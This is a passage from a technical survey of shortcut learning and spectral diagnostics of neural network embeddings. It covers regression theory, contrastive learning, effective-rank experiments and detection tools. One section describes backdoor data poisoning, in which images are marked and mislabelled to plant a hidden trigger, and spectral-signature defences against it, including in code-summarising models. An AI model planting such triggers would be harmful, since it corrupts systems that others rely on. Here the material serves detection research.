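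Their model is linear regression with a *ridge penalty*, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Reliance is zero on average without the penalty, provided there is enough data to determine the weights uniquely. With the penalty, reliance depends on two properties of the data.

The first is how much the shortcut part still varies once the core part is known. A small value means the model can hardly separate the two parts. In the two-feature model with $a = b = 1$, the value is $1 - \rho^2$, or 0.19 at a bias ratio of 95%. Bombari and Mondelli use the same two-by-two matrix for coloured digits, but to describe the inputs rather than the embeddings.

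The second is the simplicity of the shortcut, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. Pixels in a plain blue background vary together, so most of their variance lies along a few directions. The model can use such a direction with a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. The upper bound on reliance rises with this eigenvalue and falls as the unexplained variation grows.

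A ridge penalty of 0.1 in the noise-free two-feature model gives the same weights as the spread of 0.1 above, 0.725 for the bird and 0.225 for the background, because both add 0.1 to each eigenvalue before dividing by it. This shrinks the weights most along the direction of the bias-conflicting images because that direction has so little variance.

Bombari and Mondelli tested the role of simplicity on photographs of boats and trucks. They partly *whitened* the backgrounds (evened out the variance across directions) and divided the largest eigenvalue by the total so that the overall size of the background pattern would not matter. The trained regression relied less on the background as they whitened it more.

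They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that minimises test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on test data from the same pool would therefore choose a model that relies on the shortcut.

The exact results assume Gaussian inputs and a linear relation between the core part and the label. Bombari and Mondelli extend them to a very wide network with a fixed, random first layer, and find that it behaves like linear regression with a penalty even if the developer sets none. This helps explain why networks trained without a penalty still use shortcuts. However, because the first layer is fixed, training cannot change the embeddings it produces. The theory therefore explains why a head would use a shortcut but leaves open whether training weakens the core component.

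### Availability and predictivity

A feature's eigenvalue is one measure of how easy the feature is to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, two hidden features determine a 100-number input, and multiplying one feature's contribution by a constant makes that feature more available. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, because using a correlated feature can be justified to some extent.

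When both features predicted the label equally well, the networks relied more on the more available one. If that feature was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference. For a two-layer network with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, they find that the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and separation between the class averages. Suppose a core feature predicts 90% of labels and a shortcut predicts 85%. Their formulas give separations of 1.28 and 1.04, so the output is more sensitive to the shortcut once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the core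 feature.

This formula predicts which feature dominates but gives little information about the size of the effect, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. It also relies on a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel and assumes very tight clusters. Lim and colleagues call the latter assumption risky because real data are widely scattered, and in their own analysis the lasting influence of large clusters comes entirely from that scatter.

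The experiments with images do not need these approximations. A ResNet-18 classified pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. It favoured the object that covered more pixels, even if its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the networks were more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Their accuracy on bias-conflicting images improved when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

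Fazla and Hashemi combine availability and correlation in a simple condition. In their theoretical model, training picks up the shortcut first if

$$\beta_s(2q - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The factor $2q-1$ is the correlation $\rho$ of the two-feature model. At a bias ratio of 95%, the shortcut has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and at 75% it has to be twice as strong. The strengths are unknown quantities in the theory, so an evaluator can't use the condition to predict what a given network will do. It also holds only for an unspecified early period of training, in a network with a fixed kernel.

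### How a learned shortcut can hold back the core feature

A fixed kernel gives the order in which a network fits patterns, but it assumes that the features stay the same, and the suppression route requires them to change. Li and colleagues drop this assumption and describe training as a game between examples that reinforce different parts of the network. In their account, the balance between shortcut and core features shifts during training with noise in the data, randomness in the training steps and competition between gradients.

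*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most direct mathematical account of suppression. It analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers are trained. The label depends on whether two of the inputs have the same sign, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label in most examples.

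Training begins with a short phase in which the signs of the network's weights line up with the cue. The network's response to the cue then grows exponentially, while its response to the core feature grows from a much smaller start. Learning the cue later suppresses learning of the core feature, because the worse the network fits an example, the more that example contributes to a training step. Once the network uses the cue to fit the bias-aligned examples well, they contribute almost nothing, and the bias-conflicting examples are too rare to drive the learning of the core feature. Accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and zero on bias-conflicting ones, even with about enough data for the network to learn the core feature without the cue.

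The full proof requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, so it does not cover a constant share such as the 5% in Waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated constant shares in 100 dimensions. When the share was large enough, several neurons learned the core feature later in training, while others kept the cue. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 0.28 if 5% of the examples are bias-conflicting and 0.09 if 1% are.

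In the two-feature model, late learning would mean that $b$ grows first and $a$ catches up. The participation ratio on a balanced sample would then be low early in training and rise later, so an evaluator could reach different conclusions about two checkpoints of the same network. Late learning could also explain why the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues did much worse on its worst group when they stopped training early.

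### Contrastive learning

In self-supervised training, the cue can dominate the embeddings even when it is uncorrelated with the class in the training data. In *contrastive learning*, a common form of this training, the network learns to match altered copies, or views, of the same image and to separate unrelated images. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version called spectral contrastive learning, whose best embeddings come directly from the eigenvectors of a matrix. Each entry of that matrix is the probability that two views come from the same image.

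Their simplified dataset has two classes, two cue values and four groups of equal size, so class and cue are uncorrelated. Let $s$ be the probability that two views of an image agree in both respects, $u$ that they agree only in the cue, $v$ that they agree only in the class, and $w$ that they agree in neither. Apart from a common factor, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_{\text{cue}} = s + u - v - w, \qquad \lambda_{\text{class}} = s + v - u - w.$$

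The cue has the larger eigenvalue whenever $u$ exceeds $v$, meaning that the alterations destroy the class more often than they destroy the cue. For example, cropping a photograph of a bird on a lake could cut out the bird and leave the water.

For example, if $s$ = 0.70, $u$ = 0.20, $v$ = 0.08 and $w$ = 0.02, the eigenvalues are 0.80 for the cue and 0.56 for the class. The variance of the embeddings along each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue, so the participation ratio on a balanced sample is 1.94, close to the maximum of 2. But if the embedding can hold only one of the two directions, this modest difference between the eigenvalues is enough to make it keep the cue and lose the class, and the participation ratio drops to 1.

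Hamidieh and colleagues estimated these probabilities on four image datasets by training classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and measuring their errors on altered images. The alterations changed the class more often than the cue on all four. They also found that balancing the groups during self-supervised training did not consistently improve the embeddings. This is consistent with the theory, because balancing changes the correlation in the data but not what the alterations destroy. The theory covers only a toy dataset and one loss, while most of their experiments used a different training method, SimSiam.

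*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi et al., 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model with several features. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all of them, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only those with the highest variance. If the class feature is not among these, its weight is exactly zero. Other solutions with the same loss do keep the class feature, so the result depends on whether training tends toward small weights. This is plausible for gradient descent but not proven here.

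A larger embedding can solve this problem. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues gave each image an extra channel containing a random bit that was unrelated to the class and shared by both views of the image. Widening a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 units raised class accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4%, although a wider network also has more capacity. But more dimensions do not always help. Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution still drops the class feature if the alterations disturb it while preserving a very large set of irrelevant features.

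The irrelevant features in this analysis do not predict the class, so they are not shortcuts in the strict sense. In the limited-dimension case, the proof also assumes that every combination of features is equally common. The proof shows that training can remove the core component even when the cue and label are uncorrelated. A low rank on a balanced sample would then reflect the training method rather than a bias in the data.

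## Experiments in which stronger shortcuts lowered the rank

The claim that shortcuts lower the effective rank of embeddings comes from Park and colleagues, who trained networks on data with weaker and stronger shortcuts and compared the spectra. They also tested whether forcing embeddings into fewer directions made the networks rely more on the shortcut.

### Networks trained at rising bias ratios

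The two main datasets let the researchers set the bias ratio. In Color-MNIST, the task is again to recognise handwritten digits, and the shortcut is the background colour. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the shortcut is the type of corruption applied to each photograph, such as a particular kind of noise. With ten classes, a cue chosen at random matches the label in 10% of the images, so an unbiased dataset has a bias ratio of 10%, compared with 50% in Waterbirds.

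Park and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers on Color-MNIST and a pretrained ResNet-18 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and took the embeddings from the last layer before the head. They also trained a small vision transformer on each dataset and used its encoder's output as the embeddings. In all four cases, the effective rank fell as the bias ratio rose.

They measure effective rank as the entropy of the singular values' shares of the total, without the final exponential, so differences look smaller in their graphs than they would on the usual scale. With natural logarithms, a drop in entropy from 4.0 to 3.5 is a drop in effective rank from 55 to 33.

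The table lists the bias ratio and each network's accuracy on unbiased test images. It also lists the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) divided by the number of dimensions.

| Bias ratio in training | Color-MNIST: accuracy | Color-MNIST: nuclear norm | Corrupted CIFAR-10: accuracy | Corrupted CIFAR-10: nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unbiased) | 99.87% | 2.47 | 78.71% | 7.12 |
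| 95% | 88.27% | 2.56 | 46.15% | 5.92 |
| 98% | 68.13% | 2.56 | 34.18% | 6.34 |
| 99% | 36.21% | 2.59 | 26.76% | 6.54 |
| 99.5% | 13.61% | 2.46 | 20.94% | 6.51 |

If the test colours are random, a tenth of the digits are bias-aligned. Assuming the network gets all of those right, its accuracy on the bias-conflicting digits is about 87% after training at 95%, but only 4% after training at 99.5%. The first network mostly recognises digits, while the second relies almost entirely on colour. A rank below the unbiased network's can therefore occur with anything from moderate to nearly complete reliance on the shortcut.

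The nuclear norm does not fall steadily as the bias gets stronger. On Color-MNIST it is almost identical for the least and the most biased network, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it drops at 95% bias and then mostly rises again. Park and colleagues suggest that a few very large singular values hide the changes in the rest. Effective rank does not depend on the overall scale of the singular values.

When each network's singular values were scaled so that the largest was 1, the first few were about as large in the biased network as in the unbiased one, or larger. The rest fell off much faster in the biased network. The shortcut was thus associated with a weaker tail, not just with one dominant direction.

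The choice of summary number affects whether an evaluator detects this pattern. Suppose an embedding has 256 singular values, ten equal to 1 and 246 equal to 0.1. If the small ones shrink to 0.02, the effective rank computed from singular values drops by 70%, from 178 to 54. The participation ratio, computed from the eigenvalues, drops by only about a third, from 15.5 to 10.2. The gap between the first two eigenvalues stays at zero, so an evaluator who looked only for a single dominant direction would miss the change.

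### Which images the rank describes

Park and colleagues describe the images they used to compute the spectrum only as "a batch of n samples from a dataset". If each network embedded images from its own training set, the changing mix of images (the composition route) may account for some or all of the fall in rank.

The sample's composition could have a large effect on the rank. A hypothetical encoder could record digit and colour separately and equally strongly, using ten numbers for each, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Its centred embeddings would vary along 18 directions, nine for the digit and nine for the colour. On images with random colours, all 18 directions would have the same variance, so the effective rank would be 18. The effective rank computed from singular values would fall to 13.6 on a sample with a bias ratio of 95%, and to 11.0 at 99.5%. A graph of rank against bias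 ratio would therefore slope downwards, as the reported graphs do, even though the encoder stayed the same.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that the Color-MNIST network trained at a 95% bias ratio still encoded the digit. They froze its embeddings and trained a decoder to reconstruct images from them. When given the embeddings of bias-conflicting images, the decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour well. They show a random selection of reconstructions but report no success rate, so the digit component may still have been weaker than in the unbiased network. But the digit had not disappeared, so a fall in rank at this bias ratio does not prove that the encoder has lost the core feature.

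Park and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on networks trained on photographs of faces with *SimCLR*, a widely used form of contrastive learning. They varied the temperature, which sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar unrelated images. Effective rank and accuracy on bias-conflicting images were highly correlated across the settings. The bias ratio of the training data stayed the same, so a changing mix of images is a less likely explanation for the correlation. However, the temperature could have affected rank and accuracy separately.

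### Forcing the embeddings to be redundant

To test whether a low rank can itself increase reliance, Park and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that rewards correlations between the numbers in the embedding. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the $i$-th and $j$-th numbers across a batch of images, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2.$$

Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by pushing the correlations towards 1 or −1. If all the numbers were perfectly correlated, the embeddings would lie along a single line. The penalty uses no labels, so it can be added to both supervised and self-supervised training.

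There is a simple link to the participation ratio. Suppose we rescale each of the $d$ numbers to a variance of 1, so that the covariance matrix becomes the matrix $C$. Its eigenvalues then add up to $d$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of $C$. Writing $S$ for the part of that sum off the diagonal, we get

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{d^2}{d + S}.$$

The penalty is $-S$, so minimising it minimises the participation ratio of the rescaled embeddings. Even modest correlations greatly reduce this ratio in a wide embedding. If an embedding has 256 numbers and the average squared correlation between pairs of them is 0.1, the participation ratio is 9.7, compared with 256 if they were uncorrelated.

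The clearest result comes from Color-MNIST at a bias ratio of only 60%. With ordinary training, misleading colours barely affected the network, which reached 99.49% accuracy on bias-aligned images and 97.81% on bias-conflicting ones. With the penalty, accuracy was still 96.25% on bias-aligned images but only 38.15% on bias-conflicting ones. The colours predicted the labels equally well in both runs, so the penalty caused the difference in reliance on colour.

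The effect was smaller on more realistic images, as the table shows. In the chest X-rays, most pneumonia scans came from one collection and most healthy scans from another, so a model could use the source of the scan as a shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Training | Bias-conflicting accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, background colour (60% bias ratio) | Supervised | 97.81% | 38.15% |
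| Pneumonia, source of the X-ray | Supervised | 29.75% | 17.10% |
| Gender, age | SimCLR | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Race, gender | SimCLR | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| Heavy makeup, gender | SimCLR | 46.9% | 43.9% |

In a version of Color-MNIST with two background colours, the left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. After ordinary training, the network relied mainly on the left colour. It classified 96.6% of images correctly when only the right colour was misleading, but only 29.3% when only the left colour was misleading. The penalty lowered these accuracies to 41.6% and 8.7%. The network now relied heavily on both colours.

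These experiments show that narrowing the embedding can cause reliance on a shortcut, probably because a network with few directions available keeps the features that are easy to learn and drops the rest. The decoder experiment fits this explanation. At a bias ratio of 95%, the decoder produced blurred digits from embeddings trained with the penalty, and it often drew the digit that usually appeared with the background colour instead of the one in the image.

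A detector has to make the opposite inference, from a low rank to a shortcut. This inference is reliable only if networks that come to rely on a shortcut without any penalty end up with a low rank, and networks that don't rely on one keep a higher rank. The penalty experiments don't test either condition. The evidence for the first condition is the comparison across bias ratios, which is subject to uncertainty about the sample.

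The penalty also affects features that are not shortcuts. Park and colleagues pasted randomly chosen digits onto photographs of objects and trained SimCLR encoders on these images. They then trained one linear probe to classify the digit and another to classify the object. The stronger the penalty, the better the digit probe did relative to the object probe, even though the digit carried no information about the object. Narrow embeddings seem to favour easy features in general, including those that don't predict the label and so are not shortcuts.

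Park and colleagues report that raising the rank of SimCLR embeddings by explicitly decorrelating the numbers in them did not remove the bias, though they give no figures for this. So a network with less redundant embeddings does not necessarily rely less on shortcuts.

### Dominant directions in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning does not use labels, so a cue's ability to predict them cannot lead the network to learn it. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The embeddings of two views of the same image still became similar faster during training for bias-aligned images than for bias-conflicting ones.

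Their explanation resembles LaBonte and Muthukumar's account of supervised training. The network can use an easy feature to tell apart most of the bias-aligned majority, and there are too few bias-conflicting images for it to learn the harder feature.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the singular values fell off faster after training at a bias ratio of 99.5% than at 95%. This agrees with the supervised results but has the same weakness, because they measured the embeddings of training images, and the two sets of embeddings may have come from different mixes of images as well as different encoders. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how biased SimCLR becomes on such data. Park and colleagues left Color-MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their main self-supervised experiments because they found that SimCLR networks were already insensitive to the shortcuts in those datasets.

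More recent work examines how the spectrum develops during training. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that spurious features tend to dominate the early *modes* of the spectrum (a mode is one direction and its share of the variance). This produces a collapsed or low-rank embedding, which contains less information for later tasks to use. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) also identifies early reliance on the dominant singular modes as the spectral signature of learning spurious features.

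Ghanooni and colleagues' remedy is the opposite of the redundancy penalty. It pushes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix towards equality, and needs no labels or other information about the shortcut. They report consistent gains in robustness and in transfer to other tasks, with both SimCLR and SimSiam.

This is compatible with the failed attempt to debias SimCLR by decorrelation, because decorrelating features need not flatten their spectrum. The four columns in the earlier table of eight images are uncorrelated, yet one has four times the variance of another. A network could satisfy a decorrelation penalty and still put most of its variance into the background, which a flattening penalty would discourage.

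The gains make it more plausible that dominant directions do harm, but they don't show that the harm is shortcut learning. A richer embedding can also help on tasks without shortcuts, as the improvement in transfer suggests. A flattening penalty also makes a network's spectrum more even by design, so a high effective rank in a network trained with one is weaker evidence that it has avoided shortcuts.

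### From a trend to a detector

Park and colleagues had an unbiased counterpart for every biased network. An evaluator usually has no such model for comparison, and so doesn't know whether an entropy of 3.5 is low for the model being evaluated.

Training such a twin requires data in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Anyone with that data can run the original model on it and measure the loss of accuracy directly, which is more informative than comparing two ranks. The spectrum would be most useful when nobody knows the cue, but the twin isn't available in that case.

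Even with a good reference value, effective rank would not account for the head, as last-layer retraining on Waterbirds showed. In a further experiment, Park and colleagues trained an encoder on Color-MNIST with random colours and put two different heads on it. The head trained on unbiased images classified 96.14% of the bias-conflicting test images correctly, while the one trained at a bias ratio of 99.5% classified 69.99% correctly. Because both models use the same encoder, their embeddings have the same effective rank, so no threshold on it could pass one model and flag the other.

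*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) found a similar split in networks trained on the celebrity faces. A network trained to minimise the loss of its worst group reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. A new head trained on its frozen embeddings with the biased data reached 40.7%, hardly better than the 40.0% for a new head on an ordinarily trained network. The embeddings would therefore have supported a biased classifier, although the network's own head was fairly robust.

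Their work also illustrates how easily a geometric measure can reflect the composition of the data, even when the evaluator has labels for the cue. One of their indices compares two directions in the embedding space. The first runs from the average embedding of one class to the average of the other, and the second runs between the averages for the two values of the cue. With two classes, the index is the squared cosine of the angle between these directions, so it equals 1 when they lie along the same line.

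This index does not reliably measure how thoroughly a network confuses birds with backgrounds. In the two-feature model with a bias ratio of 95%, an encoder that represents bird and background equally strongly has an index of 0.99, while an encoder that ignores the background completely gets a worse score of exactly 1. The second encoder scores 1 because most images with water contain waterbirds, so the average for water lies towards the waterbirds. Deng and colleagues make the same point in general terms and state that the index does not measure causal reliance.

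Park and colleagues used the redundancy penalty to train a deliberately biased classifier, and treated the training images it got wrong as probable bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, 54.77% of the images selected this way were bias-conflicting, and they made up 55.01% of all the bias-conflicting images. For *Just Train Twice*, which also starts from a classifier's errors, the figures were 48.95% and 48.75%. These figures measure how well each method finds individual images in a dataset already known to contain a shortcut. Park and colleagues' method finds them from labelled mistakes, not from the spectrum, so its figures don't measure how often effective rank identifies models that rely on a shortcut.

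Giving extra weight to the selected images improved the main model. In the task with gender as the label and age as the shortcut, accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 36.4% to 59.5%. Most of that gain did not require a low-rank network, because accuracy reached 53.0% when Park and colleagues instead selected the images using the main model's mistakes.

To establish a threshold for effective rank, researchers would need many models whose reliance on a shortcut they had measured independently, for example by changing the background behind the same bird. Some of the models should rely on a shortcut and others not, and both kinds should vary in architecture, training method and number of classes. The researchers would then fix the threshold on some of the models and use the rest to measure the *hit rate* (the share of shortcut-reliant models that the test flags) and the *false-alarm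 rate* (the share of other models that it flags). The experiments of Park and colleagues provide neither rate. They compare a handful of bias ratios on two artificial datasets, and every biased network had a very strong shortcut in its training data.

The false-alarm rate would matter as much as the hit rate. Suppose one model in ten relies on a shortcut, and a test flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 90 that rely on a shortcut and 90 that do not, so half of its alarms would be false.

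## Finding out what the dominant directions encode

Effective rank and the related numbers describe how unevenly the variance is spread, but they can't be used to identify a cue. Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix has an *eigenvector*, the direction along which the variance of the embeddings equals that eigenvalue. An image's position along this direction is its *projection*, which the evaluator computes by subtracting the average embedding from the image's embedding and taking the dot product with the eigenvector. The evaluator can then check whether the projections vary with the background, the bird or something else. The simplest checks need no labels, while the most specific ones need a task label and a background label for every image.

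### Images at the ends of an axis

Without labels, an evaluator can sort the images by their projection on the first eigenvector, look at a few dozen from each end, and repeat this for the next few eigenvectors. If the images at one end mostly show lakes and those at the other mostly show forests, that eigenvector may encode the background.

On a biased sample, the most extreme images can be ambiguous. In the two-feature model with both components intact and a bias ratio of 95%, the first eigenvector gives bird and background equal weight. One end therefore holds waterbirds on water and the other holds landbirds on land, and either feature could explain the split. Only the bias-conflicting images can show which feature determines the position, and here they lie exactly in the middle. With the weakened core component, a waterbird on land has a projection of −0.95, close to the −1.02 of a landbird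 on land, so the background clearly determines the position. But only 5% of the images with a land background show waterbirds, and a random sample of 25 of them would include no waterbird 28% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to look at many images near each end to find the bias-conflicting ones.

An eigenvector may also mix several features. On a balanced sample, the intact encoder's embeddings have two equal eigenvalues, and any two perpendicular directions describe them equally well, so the software might return one axis for the bird and one for the background, or two mixtures of both. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can rotate the axes. A simple precaution is to compute the eigenvectors on two random halves of the images and interpret only the directions that agree.

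### Spectra within a class

Evaluators normally have the task labels, which they need to measure accuracy, so they can also compute a separate spectrum for each class. Among the waterbirds of the two-feature model, only the background varies. If a share $q$ of them appear on water, the variance due to the background is $4q(1-q)b^2$. With $b = 1$, this is 0.19 at $q = 0.95$, 0.04 at $q = 0.99$, and zero if every waterbird in the sample appears on water. A stronger shortcut thus contributes less variance within a class, and differences in plumage may easily contribute more.

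Comparing the spectra of different classes can reveal a shortcut that affects them unequally. If 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water but the landbirds were split evenly between the two backgrounds, the background variance would be 0.19 in one class and 1 in the other. In the Waterbirds dataset, both classes have the same bias ratio, so their background variances would not differ.

In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the spectra of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 11 pretrained image networks. For each position in the spectrum, they correlated the eigenvalue with the accuracy of the class. Most eigenvalues were larger in the classes with lower accuracy, and the strongest correlation averaged −0.69 across the networks. They explain this theoretically for a linear classifier, where a class with more spread in the direction the classifier uses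 has more examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

This result has limited implications for shortcut detection. The first few eigenvalues, where a dominant cue would appear, correlated only weakly with accuracy in most networks. The decay exponent did not correlate strongly either. The overall height of the fitted line did (−0.68 on average), so the useful information was in the scale of the spectrum, which effective rank ignores.

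Kaushik and colleagues also built a score from the ratio of two values in a ranked list of the classes. Across networks, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy gap between the 100 best and 100 worst classes. But the study concerns gaps between classes, and a class may be spread out because it contains varied objects, with no shortcut involved.

### Outliers along a class's top direction

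A class's top direction can also help find individual suspicious images. Researchers first used it this way against *backdoor* attacks, in which an attacker plants a shortcut by adding a small mark to some training images and giving them a wrong label. For example, the attacker might add one grey pixel to some images of aeroplanes and label them "bird". The trained network works normally on clean images but classifies images with the grey pixel as birds.

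Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following test. They train a network on the suspect data and compute the embeddings $z_i$ of all images with a given label. They then subtract the average $\bar z$, find the top eigenvector $v$ and give each image the score

$$\tau_i = \big((z_i - \bar z) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

They remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images they expect, and retrain the network from scratch.

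They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify more than 90% of marked test images. In many cases the test removed all the poisoned images, and the error on marked images fell to within one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's. Adding marked cars to the cat class raised the first singular value they report from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on raw pixels, which suggests training had amplified the mark.

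Tran and colleagues also prove when the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned images in the class, $\Delta$ the distance between the average poisoned and average clean embedding, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top eigenvector separates the two groups almost completely if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Rarer poisoned images therefore need a larger separation.

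The same score could find bias-conflicting images. In the two-feature model, 95% of the waterbirds have a background value of +1 and the rest −1, so the average is 0.9. A waterbird on water gets a score of 0.01, and a waterbird on land gets 3.61. The squared distance between the groups is 4, so the proof applies if the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.18. The outliers in a poisoned class carry the planted cue, whereas the outliers among the waterbirds lack the usual cue. An evaluator must therefore compare the outliers with the rest of the class to find out what the cue is. The procedure selects a fixed number of images from every class, so selection alone is not evidence that anything is wrong.

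The test was less reliable in later work than the first results suggested. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it detected none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because the embeddings of poisoned and clean images were barely separated.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, attacked models that summarise computer code and varied three of the test's settings: the number of eigenvectors (from 1 to 50), the share of data removed and the model that supplied the embeddings. In six of nine attack scenarios, the best settings differed from the usual ones and lowered the attack's success rate by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. In one scenario, the attack worked every time with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones. These comparisons favour the best settings because the researchers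 identified them by running the attacks and measuring the outcome, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do. No single configuration was best in every scenario.

They also found that the share of poisoned examples the test removed correlated only weakly with the attack's success after retraining, so the number of poisoned examples found is a poor measure of the defense's success. The same could happen with natural shortcuts. Finding most of the bias-conflicting images doesn't show how much the model relies on the shortcut.

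### Matching an axis to a suspected nuisance

If the evaluator has measured a suspected cue for each example, they can correlate it with the projections instead of judging by eye. In studies of gene activity in individual cells, for example, the number of genes detected in a cell depends partly on a technical factor, how deeply the laboratory sequences the cell's genetic material. In *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) correlated this number with each cell's position on the leading axis of the embeddings and with the length of its embedding. They took absolute values because the sign of an axis is arbitrary.

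In a comparison of three training methods on pancreas cells, one model learned to predict summaries of groups of related genes, and its effective rank rose from about 19 to nearly 40 during training. A second predicted individual genes and stayed near 19, while a third reconstructed gene activity and fell below 10. The link between the embeddings and the number of detected genes was weakest in the first model and strongest in the second, even though the third had a much lower effective rank. An evaluator who relied on rank alone would have wrongly expected the third model to have the closest link to sequencing depth.

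Some of this link may be biological, since cell types differ in how many genes they express. The same problem arises with birds. If an encoder records only the bird, its leading axis still has a correlation of 0.9 with the background on a sample with a bias ratio of 95%, because the bird itself has that correlation. Computing the correlation separately within each class removes this effect. The correlation then drops to zero for the bird-only encoder but can remain high for an encoder that records the background.

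An evaluator with background labels can also compare the two groups directly, without computing eigenvectors of the whole sample. ShortKit-ML's *Geometric Analysis*, a guide to one method in a software toolkit for detecting shortcuts, describes two measures. For the first, the software projects every embedding onto the line between the two groups' average embeddings, or *centroids*. It then computes *Cohen's d*, the difference between the groups' average projections divided by the standard deviation. The guide treats values below 0.3 as low risk and above 0.7 as high.

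The second measure compares the directions in which each group varies. The software takes the five leading eigenvectors of each group and computes the *principal angles* between the two five-dimensional subspaces, starting with the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The overlap score is the average cosine of these angles. A score of 1 means the subspaces coincide, and the guide treats a score below 0.5 as high risk.

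The overlap score ignores the positions of the groups. If changing the background shifts every embedding by the same amount, the two groups have identical subspaces and a score of 1, however large the shift. A low score can also result from noise. If a group's fifth and sixth eigenvalues are nearly equal, which of the two directions the software includes depends largely on chance.

Cohen's d has the same problem as the correlation across all images. For the bird-only encoder, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the centroids of the water and land images are 1.8 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 0.48. Cohen's d is therefore about 3.8, far above the high-risk threshold. A linear probe can mislead in the same way. It would identify the background from the bird with 95% accuracy, although the encoder does not use the background. ShortKit-ML's *Detection Methods Overview*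 classes any probe accuracy above 80% as high risk, and by default the toolkit reports a high overall risk when it finds at least two indicators. The probe and Cohen's d would both indicate high risk here, which would be misleading because class composition inflates both.

Cohen's d can also be high by chance, because the software chooses the line that separates the group averages in the same data. If we assign $n$ embeddings to each of two groups at random, the expected value is roughly

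$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2P}{n}},$$

where $P$ is the participation ratio. With 1,000 images per group, this gives 0.3 for a participation ratio of 50 but 1.0 for a ratio of 500. The guide warns against using the method when embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, and recommends at least 30 samples per group. A more direct safeguard is to shuffle the background labels many times within each class and see how large the values become by chance.

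### The angle between the task and the shortcut

With labels for both the task and the cue, an evaluator can train two linear probes on the same embeddings and compare their directions. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, calls the absolute cosine of the angle between them Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement, or CDRE:

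$$\text{CDRE} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}.$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weight vectors of the task probe and the shortcut probe. A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and a value of 1 means they lie along the same line.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three tasks with shortcuts. In the first, the models classified reviews as positive or negative, and the negative reviews were in capitals while the positive ones were in lower case. The second used the same reviews, but positive ones began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In the third, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the shortcut was the share of words the sentences had in common. At every tenth of the training run, Singh trained both probes on every layer, using a separate balanced set of 100 reviews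 or 500 sentence pairs.

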